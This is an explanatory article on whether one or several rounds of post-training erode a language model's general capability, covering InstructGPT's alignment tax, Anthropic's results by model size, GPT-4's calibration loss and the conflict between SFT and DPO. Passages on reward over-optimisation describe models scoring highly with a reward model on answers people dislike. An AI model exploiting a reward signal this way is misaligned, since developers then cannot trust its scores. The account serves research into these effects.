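# How one round and repeated rounds of post-training affect a language model's general capability

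## The assumption, and what counts as a round

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge of facts, languages and code. In post-training, developers train the resulting base model further, using example answers, human judgments of which answer is better, and rewards for correct solutions. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant by changing the same weights that store what it learned in pretraining. Even so, researchers often assume that one round of post-training leaves the model's other abilities unchanged.

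In the introduction to an undated online summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Mohit Raghavendra describes the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. Raghavendra adds that developers may repeat this sequence several times, mostly for "performance maximization", and proceeds "assuming one round of it doesn't lead to a loss of generality". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar belief behind longer pipelines, an "implicit bet" that each step adds new capabilities and the model keeps its broad knowledge of the world.

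The assumption has reasonable support from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its abilities and knowledge in pretraining and that post-training supplies only style and format. If that were right, a round of post-training would do little damage to general capability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) re-examines the hypothesis.

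Research in the older field of continual learning, which studies networks that learn one thing after another, suggests the opposite. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve the number one, then the sums that involve two. After a single pass through the second set, the network could no longer do the first. Researchers named this effect catastrophic forgetting. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about today's assistants in *Continual Learning in Transition*, writing that every new round of updating "risks eroding what earlier rounds established".

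Raghavendra's phrase has two possible meanings. Taken literally, it means that the model still has its general capability after one round. But "without loss of generality" is also an idiom in mathematics. A proof may assume that x is no larger than y when swapping the two changes nothing, because proving one case then proves the other. In that sense, the phrase means that a researcher can learn what there is to learn about many rounds by studying one. The phrase appears in a passage that sets up the experiments, which favours the mathematical meaning, but the words "lead to" favour the literal one. Evidence from actual models bears on both.

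Either of the two claims could be true without the other. If every round reduced a model's general capability by the same small amount, one round would be a fair sample of many, but the model would still have lost something. Or the first round might be harmless and the fifth ruinous. A before-and-after test on tasks outside the training data provides evidence about the literal claim, that the model loses no general capability. Testing the methodological claim, that one round can stand for many, requires comparing first rounds with later ones. There is already reason to doubt that claim, because a second round may begin from weights that the first has changed, a complication that doesn't arise when swapping x and y.

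### The steps of one round

A round is one pass through the post-training recipe, usually supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from the base model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). One of the paper's sample prompts, which the researchers wrote to resemble real customer requests, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A base model has learned only to continue text, so it might answer with five ideas, or it might write another similar request, since such requests often appear together on the web.

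Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by demonstration. A person writes a good list of five ideas, and training raises the probability that the model produces exactly those words after that prompt. OpenAI's contractors and customers supplied about 13,000 training prompts for this step. The training loss penalizes any probability the model assigns to a different list, even one that is just as good.

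Preference tuning starts from comparisons, which people can make faster than they can write model answers. The SFT model produces two or more lists of career advice and a person marks the better one. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to the judgments through their difference:

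$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

If one list scores a point higher than another, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a person prefers it. The language model then writes new lists, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in InstructGPT's case, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No person reads these lists. This kind of training uses on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained.

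The weak point is the reward model. It learned from answers by the SFT model, and as training moves the language model away from those, the scores become less trustworthy. A model can end up with high scores for answers that people don't like, a failure researchers call over-optimisation. The standard guard is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over answers has moved from another. Suppose the SFT model answers the career prompt with a numbered list half the time and with a chatty paragraph the other half. If the trained model gives the numbered list 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the natural-logarithm unit); if it gives nothing but numbered lists, 0.69. During training each answer earns

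$$\text{reward} - \beta \log \frac{\text{its probability under the model in training}}{\text{its probability under the reference model}}$$

where the reference model is a frozen copy from the start of reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes β as the control on this leash: a larger β keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller one leaves more freedom to chase reward.

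The KL penalty only partly protects general capability. In InstructGPT the reference is the SFT model, so the penalty does nothing to reverse the changes SFT already made to the base model. Training also computes the penalty only on the training prompts. If those prompts include career advice but no arithmetic in Swahili, the model could drift from its reference on the arithmetic without increasing the penalty.

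*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. Under the penalised objective above, the best possible model gives each answer a probability equal to the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives the reward implied by any pair of trained model and reference model. DPO can therefore train directly on the pairs of career lists, raising the probability of the preferred list relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. It adjusts the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Unlike RLHF, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons,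 and the model generates no new answers during training.

Because that formula multiplies by the reference model's probabilities, an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward. The ideal result of preference tuning is therefore a reweighting of answers the model could already give. This reweighting can still make a good answer so rare that no user ever sees it.

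### Three ways to repeat

"Multiple rounds" can describe quite different procedures. Ouyang and colleagues write that the comparison and reinforcement learning steps "can be iterated continuously". Each iteration collects judgments on the current best model, trains a new reward model, and then trains "a new policy", meaning the model that produces the answers. In that sentence, they do not specify which weights the new policy starts from, which matters a great deal for forgetting.

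In a restarted round, developers use newly collected data but go back to the base model. In a continued round, they go on training the weights left by the round before. A stage is something smaller, one training step inside a pipeline, such as SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning on mathematics. In outline:

```
RESTARTED ROUNDS
  base model + data 1                              ->  model 1
  base model + data 1 and/or data from model 1     ->  model 2

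CONTINUED ROUNDS
  base model + data 1                              ->  model 1
  model 1    + data 2 (data 1 optional)            ->  model 2

STAGES WITHIN A ROUND
  base model       + example answers               ->  SFT model
  SFT model        + preference pairs              ->  preference-tuned model
  preference-tuned + mathematics problems          ->  final model
```

Restarted rounds pass on only data. A fault in model 1 can reach model 2 through answers that developers reuse, but developers discard the damaged weights. Continued rounds pass on the weights, including every unintended change in them. Stages do too, but each stage also has its own objective, which may conflict with that of an earlier stage.

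Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options directly. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a model with 410 million parameters, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They varied the preference data used to train each round's reward model (the newest set, a sample from all sets, or everything so far). They also varied whether the language model started each round from the SFT model (a restart from one step after the base model), from the latest weights, or from a point partway between a round's initial and final weights.

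Going back to the SFT model and keeping all the preference data worked best. The effect of the starting weights is clearer when the data rule is held fixed. With a sample from all rounds in both cases, models that returned to the SFT weights improved every round, while models that continued from the latest weights over-optimised in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the stand-in judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The partway option improved steadily but did not catch up with returning to the SFT weights. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning that the model's answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Drift also accumulates across continued rounds, since each one starts further from the SFT model than the last.

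The experiment is small, and it measured how highly a simulated judge rated the answers, which is not the same as general capability. Still, it is some evidence against the methodological reading of Raghavendra's phrase, because both sets of models had the same kind of first round but differed greatly by the fourth.

Actual recipes mix the three forms. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, count six rounds for Meta's Llama 3. Each round has its own reward model, a filtering step, SFT and DPO, so there are stages inside rounds. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, makes a single pass through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The DeepSeek R1 recipe of 2025 lists SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and reinforcement learning again. That sequence could be two rounds or one pipeline of four stages, and the step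 names alone don't show which weights each step starts from.

### What "general capability" includes

General capability here means performance across tasks and knowledge that the post-training data did not target. It includes several abilities and behaviors that can improve or decline separately. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what a model can do when prompted ideally (recall facts, reason, work in many languages), what it does by default (answer or refuse, at what length), and how it carries out instructions (keep to a format, use a tool, stay consistent over a conversation).

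The opening example is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained further on legal data. Relative to the starting model, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey explicit instructions. But its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%, a loss that anyone who checked only the first two scores would have missed. The model had already been through its developer's post-training before the legal training, so this case is closer to a continued round than to a first one, but relying on those two scores would be a problem in either case.

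Tests of academic knowledge can also miss a loss. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports on assistants that were fine-tuned further to learn new facts. Their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while their scores on MMLU and GPQA, which test academic knowledge and reasoning, barely changed. The more a skill had gained from the original post-training, the more it lost afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.9. Whether this fine-tuning greatly reduced general capability therefore depends on whether the term includes following instructions.

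The variety of a model's answers is even easier to overlook. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, associates SFT with over-specialisation and reinforcement learning with preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining, but notes that reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a model's behaviour. Asked ten times for career advice, such a model may give much the same list each time. On a mathematics test, its first answer may be right more often even though it solves fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

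Even a well-chosen benchmark can hide a loss, because its score is an average. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after post-training may not have changed, or it may now fail 150 questions it used to answer correctly and pass 150 it used to fail. Harmon and colleagues count these two kinds of change separately, calling the first forgetting and the second backward transfer. They object to letting one cancel the other because items of knowledge are, in their words, "not fungible", so learning about one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

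## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant: the first measurements of a single round

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published test scores for language models before and after one round of post-training. Both compared average scores, not results on individual questions. OpenAI measured a loss of general capability and found a way to reduce it, while Anthropic found a loss only in its smaller models. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the two standard views of how post-training affects general capability go back to these results.

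### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A team of about 40 contractors wrote most of the 13,000 or so prompts for the supervised step. They trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. PPO then ran on 31,144 customer prompts for 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one answer each), so each prompt came up about eight times. For the largest model, all these steps together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

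The training worked on its intended task. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. But the models trained with plain PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They worried about it partly because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

The loss is clearest on four tests. DROP has questions about a paragraph that require some counting or comparing, such as which age group in a town is the second largest. SQuADv2 also has questions about a supplied text, but the text doesn't always contain the answer. HellaSwag has four possible continuations of a short scene, only one of which is sensible. The last test is translation from French into English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. HellaSwag's score is the percentage correct, and the others measure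 word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the task, while "few-shot" prompts add worked examples. PPO-ptx, the remedy, is PPO with pretraining text mixed in.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
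| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO lowered every score in the table, by as much as 20 points on zero-shot SQuADv2. DROP, SQuADv2 and HellaSwag each have roughly 10,000 questions, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Scores rose on some other tests, including a set of 277 questions about whether a conclusion follows from a passage, where the zero-shot score went from 56% to 70%.

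Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered seven of the eight scores. The exception was DROP with worked examples. Without examples, the SFT model scored more than 40% lower than GPT-3 on DROP, but with four example passages in the prompt, it slightly beat GPT-3. It could evidently still do the reading and the arithmetic, and may have scored lower without examples simply because it didn't give answers in the expected form. A word-overlap metric marks down a full sentence when the reference answer is "25 to 44". The PPO model's loss on DROP is harder to explain this way, because it stayed more than 7 points behind GPT-3 even with the examples.

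The difference between the SFT and PPO columns is only a rough guide to the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model in the table for 16 passes over the demonstrations, and the one they used to start PPO for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The training prompts help to explain which abilities suffered. Nearly half of the customer prompts used to train the reward model were requests for free writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, the skill that DROP and SQuADv2 test. About 96% of the data was in English. The demonstrations and the reward model therefore gave the language model little training that would preserve its reading comprehension or French.

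### Why pretraining text worked better than a stronger leash

The remedy changes the quantity that training maximises:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{RL}}}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The square brackets contain the reward r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, minus the usual KL penalty, where π^RL is the model in training and π^SFT is the frozen reference model. The coefficient β was 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. A one-point gain in reward offsets 50 nats of drift from the reference model. Over an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is enough drift to make each token about 1.6 times as likely as under the reference model.

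The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximizing it raises the probability that the model gives to passages x from GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and drew eight pretraining passages for every PPO episode. Plain PPO is the same formula with γ set to zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the pretraining text and raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Including the pretraining text with a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on both tests, and at a suitable setting it reduced the reward only slightly.

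The KL penalty in these runs tied the model to GPT-3 itself, so its failure can't be explained by an already damaged SFT reference. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data makes the difference. A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, which contained almost no French, while pretraining passages are far more varied.

The two terms also penalize a lost answer differently. If training removes the chatty paragraphs in the earlier career-advice example, the KL divergence levels off at 0.69 nats, whereas the pretraining loss on a passage grows without limit as the model's probability for that passage approaches zero. Ouyang and colleagues did not test which of the two differences mattered more.

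Mixing pretraining text into PPO, a method called PPO-ptx, restored only some of the lost capability. At 175 billion parameters, it brought few-shot SQuADv2 back level with GPT-3 and raised HellaSwag above it, but translation stayed 3 to 5 points lower and zero-shot DROP hardly changed. It also reversed some of the gains from post-training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. This rose to 52% with plain PPO but only 29% with PPO-ptx. The gap was much smaller for the largest model, which scored 75% with plain PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx. Adding pretraining text seemed worthwhile because it barely changed contractors' overall preferences. Developers and researchers have since tried many other ways of replaying old data.

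The length of training also matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, using the pretraining mix and three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model at first scored above GPT-3, then declined to slightly below it. This was a longer first round with the same recipe, not a second round on new data. It still complicates the claim that one round does no harm, because a round has no standard length, and a mix that prevents losses over one length of training may not prevent them over twice that length.

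### Anthropic's gains and losses by size

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a much more favorable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked whether training a large model to be helpful and harmless compromises its capabilities, and answered "an almost-categorical no".

Unlike OpenAI's round, Anthropic's had no supervised step on human demonstrations. The models started from context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one, and then went through reinforcement learning against a preference model (Anthropic's name for the reward model). The KL coefficient was 0.001, so small that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and they mixed in no pretraining text. If InstructGPT's capability losses were typical of RLHF, this recipe should have produced them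 too.

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over seven public tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, which they described as a severe alignment tax. The 13-billion and 52-billion models beat their base models on zero-shot prompts and matched them on few-shot prompts, which they called an "alignment bonus". The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

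The pattern was the same for programming. Anthropic took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them its ordinary conversational RLHF, which contained almost no code. The small models got worse at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the large ones got better. With the best sampling settings for each model, RLHF helped the 52-billion-parameter model solve more problems whether it had one attempt at each, 100, or any number in between.

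Anthropic also kept collecting feedback each week and retraining models from scratch, but the comparison by size already shows that one round can harm a small model's general capability without harming a large one's.

### Scale or better elicitation?

The gain at 13 and 52 billion parameters has two possible explanations. The first is that larger models may have enough capacity to learn new behaviour without overwriting old abilities. Bai and colleagues favour this as part of the answer, citing earlier research in which larger models showed less catastrophic forgetting. The second is elicitation, meaning that RLHF made the models better at showing what they could already do.

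The zero-shot and few-shot scores suggest that the gain came from elicitation. A few worked examples can show a base model what the task is, and so can training on thousands of helpful conversations. If RLHF had taught the models new facts or better reasoning, some of the advantage should have remained when both the base and RLHF models were given examples, but it disappeared. In the programming test, Bai and colleagues found that prompting the base code model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

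RLHF still left much of the models' capability unelicited. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a truly helpful model should do as well when given an instruction as an ordinary model does when given examples, and their models fell far short of that. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a little less than half the gap.

Scale may explain why the small models got worse, which elicitation does not, but the experiment has a confound. Nearly all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model was scoring the small models on answers unlike those it had learned from. The small models' training was also less stable. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from mismatched data, a possibility Bai and colleagues raise in a footnote.

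The InstructGPT results are a more serious problem for the scale explanation. Under plain PPO, the largest model lost more than the smallest on three of the four tests. Zero-shot SQuADv2 fell by 21 points at 175 billion parameters and by 7 at 1.3 billion, while translation fell by 15 and 11 points respectively. On HellaSwag, both models lost about 4 points. A larger model has more capability to lose, but that can't fully explain the larger drops, because Anthropic's larger models had no such losses.

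The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. Anthropic's set leaned towards multiple choice, while OpenAI's worst losses were on tasks where the model had to write the answer. But both sets include HellaSwag, and scores on it fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. The reward models are another possible cause. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size because training larger ones was unstable, so the reward model for its largest language model was about a thirtieth of that model's size. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were harder to exploit. Nobody ran an experiment with one recipe, one set of tests and matched reward models at each size, which would separate these causes. The safest conclusion is that a large model can keep its average scores through a round of RLHF, but that size alone doesn't guarantee it.

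### GPT-4: a steady average and worse calibration

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a much stronger model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this to mean that post-training does not substantially change the base model's capability. The prompts contained worked examples, so the result agrees with Anthropic's finding that base and RLHF models perform about equally well with few-shot prompts.

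Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, an American school exam, went from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP microeconomics went from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam had 30 questions, so its drop amounts to only four more wrong answers. The medical exam, which had by far the most questions at 1,080, dropped from 77.9% to 74.7%. OpenAI's average gives it the same weight as a mathematics contest with 25 questions. If every question counts equally instead, the average gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of about 0.2. Either way, the net change on multiple-choice questions is close to zero. OpenAI did not compare the two models on written answers, because its method would have favoured the model that could follow instructions.

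The same document also reports a clear loss of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy. After post-training they no longer did, and OpenAI wrote that the process "hurts calibration significantly". Accuracy scores don't measure this, because they depend only on which option gets the highest probability, but it makes the probabilities less useful for deciding when to trust an answer.

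*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a good theoretical reason for base models to be calibrated. If a model is overconfident in the answers to which it gives more than a certain probability, scaling those probabilities down together by a small amount reduces the pretraining loss. The slope of the loss as these probabilities are scaled up or down, measured at the model's current probabilities, equals the miscalibration. Pretraining pushes that slope towards zero, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up close to calibrated.

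Preference tuning does not push a model toward calibrated probabilities. Suppose a base model gives one option 70% and another 30%, and these probabilities are well calibrated. Under the reweighting formula that DPO relies on, with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of only 0.04 for the first option would change them to about 95% and 5%. The model would still pick the same option, so its exam score would not change, but it would be badly overconfident.

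If this sharpening is all that happened, it should be easy to reverse. Anthropic's researchers tried to do this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), on a model trained the same way as the assistant of Bai and colleagues. The RLHF model initially looked very miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on several tests (it would bring the 95 and 5 above back to about 76 and 24). The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting one setting could not fix. GPT-4 may be such a case. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 states in words was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities, even after a temperature correction. GPT-4 had therefore kept some information about its own reliability that was missing from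 the probabilities OpenAI measured.

Later studies disagree about which part of a round harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions, especially with poorly distributed synthetic data, and found that RLHF afterwards added little. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models from one family and found that the base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the model trained further with DPO was not. The second result fits the theory better, since SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. But that loss calibrates a model only to its training data, so SFT can also teach false confidence if the example answers differ systematically from the truth.

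A round of post-training does not always worsen a model's calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA for models trained to reason at length before answering. The gap grew by 0.042 in a model trained with only reinforcement learning, and by 0.015 and 0.073 in two trained with only SFT, but shrank in models trained with both. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further SFT restored good calibration in a small Qwen model whose developer had finished its training with reinforcement learning.

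Developers could therefore often avoid or repair this loss if they looked for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that they generally don't, and that the usual benchmarks make the problem worse. Most of these benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for a higher score reward the model for guessing.

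## How SFT and preference tuning interfere within one round

A typical round trains the same weights twice, first on demonstrations (SFT) and then on preferences. Preference tuning can therefore undo part of what SFT taught, just as a later round can undo part of an earlier one. The scores for InstructGPT and GPT-4 compare a model before and after a whole round, so they don't separate the effects of the two stages.

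### What ChatGLM lost after RLHF

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe a small example from ChatGLM, a public chat assistant from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. After SFT, the model answered "who are you?" with the name "ChatGLM", as its developers had taught it. After RLHF, it called itself "an AI assistant" and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a text format that other programs can fail to read if a single bracket is missing.

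The losses occurred even though RLHF included a KL penalty to keep the model close to its SFT version. Hou and colleagues suggest that the causes were the different data used in the two stages and a reward model that may have been unable to distinguish such fine details. The larger of their two reward models matched human judgments on only 65% of test comparisons, so it could easily have scored "an AI assistant" as highly as the right name.

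A broad benchmark would probably have missed both faults. On AlignBench, 683 Chinese questions that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.37 after SFT to 6.75 after PPO. Scores fell in only two of the eight categories, professional knowledge (7.47 to 7.27) and mathematics (5.87 to 5.85). Some of the overall gain may come from length, since answers grew by about 74 tokens and GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks.

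The developers' remedy was to keep some supervised training going during preference tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_r-\beta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_S}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here L_r is the loss from preference tuning, and D_S is a small set of prompts with human-annotated answers for particular tasks. The second term rises whenever the model becomes less likely to give one of those answers. It has the same form as the extra term in PPO-ptx but uses demonstrations instead of pretraining text. Demonstrations cover fewer skills, because developers have to know which skills are at risk to choose the examples. Hou and colleagues recommend the added loss but report no comparison of training with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

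### Two theorems about the order of training

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that some interference is unavoidable, though ChatGLM's lost name could be specific to its training recipe. They prove one theorem for each order of training, assuming that both stages draw their prompts from the same distribution.

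The first theorem covers SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT has fitted its data perfectly, so that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the data do. It also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the ideal solution under a KL penalty, which is the reweighting formula behind DPO. The SFT loss then rises by

$$C_1(\beta)=E_x\left[\log E_{y}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}E_{y}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right]\geq 0$$

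where the answers y come from the SFT data. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the plain average of the exponents, so the increase can't be negative. It is zero only if all the answers that the SFT model gives to a prompt earn the same reward, in which case reinforcement learning has nothing to improve.

In the career-advice example, suppose half the demonstrations are numbered lists and half are chatty paragraphs, and reinforcement learning moves the model from an even split to 90% lists. The average SFT loss for choosing between the two forms rises from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. This increase is not a problem if people really do prefer lists. A model that fits its SFT data perfectly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change, good or bad, will raise it. The theorem therefore shows that the model has moved away from its demonstrations, but not that it has lost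 an ability.

In the second theorem, SFT follows reinforcement learning, as when developers fine-tune a finished assistant on new examples. Niu and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning has reached a local peak of the reward and that, near this peak, the reward falls at least in proportion to the model's KL divergence from it. If SFT then moves the model by more than some minimum divergence but keeps it near the peak, the reward must fall.

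The assumption already implies most of that conclusion, since every step away from a peak lowers the reward. It also fits badly with the first theorem. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty stops short of the peak, because a weaker penalty would allow a higher reward. SFT on good examples could therefore still raise the reward.

A more useful result in the same paper limits how much the second stage can change the expected reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and SFT moves the model by an average KL divergence of at most B, the expected reward can rise by at most √(2B), and the same argument gives the same limit for a fall. For example, a second stage that moves the model by 0.02 nats can change the expected reward by at most 0.2.

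Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. They trained it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using CoLA, a set of 10,657 labelled sentences from the linguistics literature. SFT made two passes over the examples. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, and gave a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

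When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the SFT loss on test examples rose immediately and ended higher than the base model's. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the base model's 0.385 (about 69%).

These results are hard to interpret. The SFT examples and the reward agreed on every label, so the two stages were not teaching different grammar. SFT loss may have risen partly because it penalises a correct label in an unfamiliar format. The fall in reward is harder to explain, since SFT on correct labels left the model slightly worse at labelling than the base model. Niu and colleagues do not report accuracy for SFT applied directly to the base model, which would show whether the order of training contributed to the fall. They also tested only this task, so the experiment provides no evidence about general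 capability.

### How DPO can lower the probability of a preferred answer

In the ideal solution, the answers with the highest reward become more likely, but actual DPO training can make them less likely. The DPO loss depends on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, if the better list of career ideas becomes half as likely and the worse list a tenth as likely, the loss falls even though the model now gives the better list less often.

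*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers during DPO. This is harmless if the probability moves to other answers that are just as good, but in some of the paper's experiments it moved to answers with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models after SFT and after DPO and found that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers dropped steeply, on both training and test data. Developers often run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, in which case DPO can directly reverse SFT's effect on those answers.

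### Training in sequence or jointly

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, put the blame on the schedule. They define a good compromise as a low value of

$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where the two f's are the DPO and SFT losses, θ stands for the model's weights, and λ sets how much DPO counts. Training in sequence never minimises this sum. It follows one loss for a while, then follows the other and ignores the first, so the model tends to end up too close to whatever the last stage wanted.

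Their proof uses a toy model with a single adjustable weight. After simplification, the two losses are

$$f_{\text{SFT}}=\log(1+e^{-\theta/2}),\qquad f_{\text{DPO}}=\log(1+e^{5+\theta/2})$$

SFT raises θ and DPO lowers it. With equal weighting, their combined loss is lowest at θ = −5. A long DPO phase lowers θ below −10, and an equally long SFT phase then raises it to zero or higher. The combined loss there is more than 0.25 above its minimum, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

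This proves only that such data exist. A model with billions of weights has far more room to satisfy both losses. However, Fernando and colleagues also give a two-weight example in which both losses are low in one region, but sequential training still misses it. They looked for conflicts in their real datasets and found some similar prompts with very different answers, though they acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive than the toy example.

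Their alternative, ALRIGHT, also switches between the two losses, but it chooses one at random at every training step, making a DPO update with probability λ and an SFT update otherwise. Neither loss therefore goes long without an update. Under the same simplified model of training, they prove that the distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero, roughly as log T/√T after T steps. A second version, MAXRIGHT, updates on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its own best value. Minimising the weighted sum directly, which they call Mix, requires computing both losses at every step and took up to 58% longer on Llama 3 8B.

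The table gives their results for that model. "Sequential" means SFT and then DPO, and a split of 3:1 means three passes of SFT and one of DPO, or the equivalent λ for the joint methods. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the reference answer in a preference dataset.

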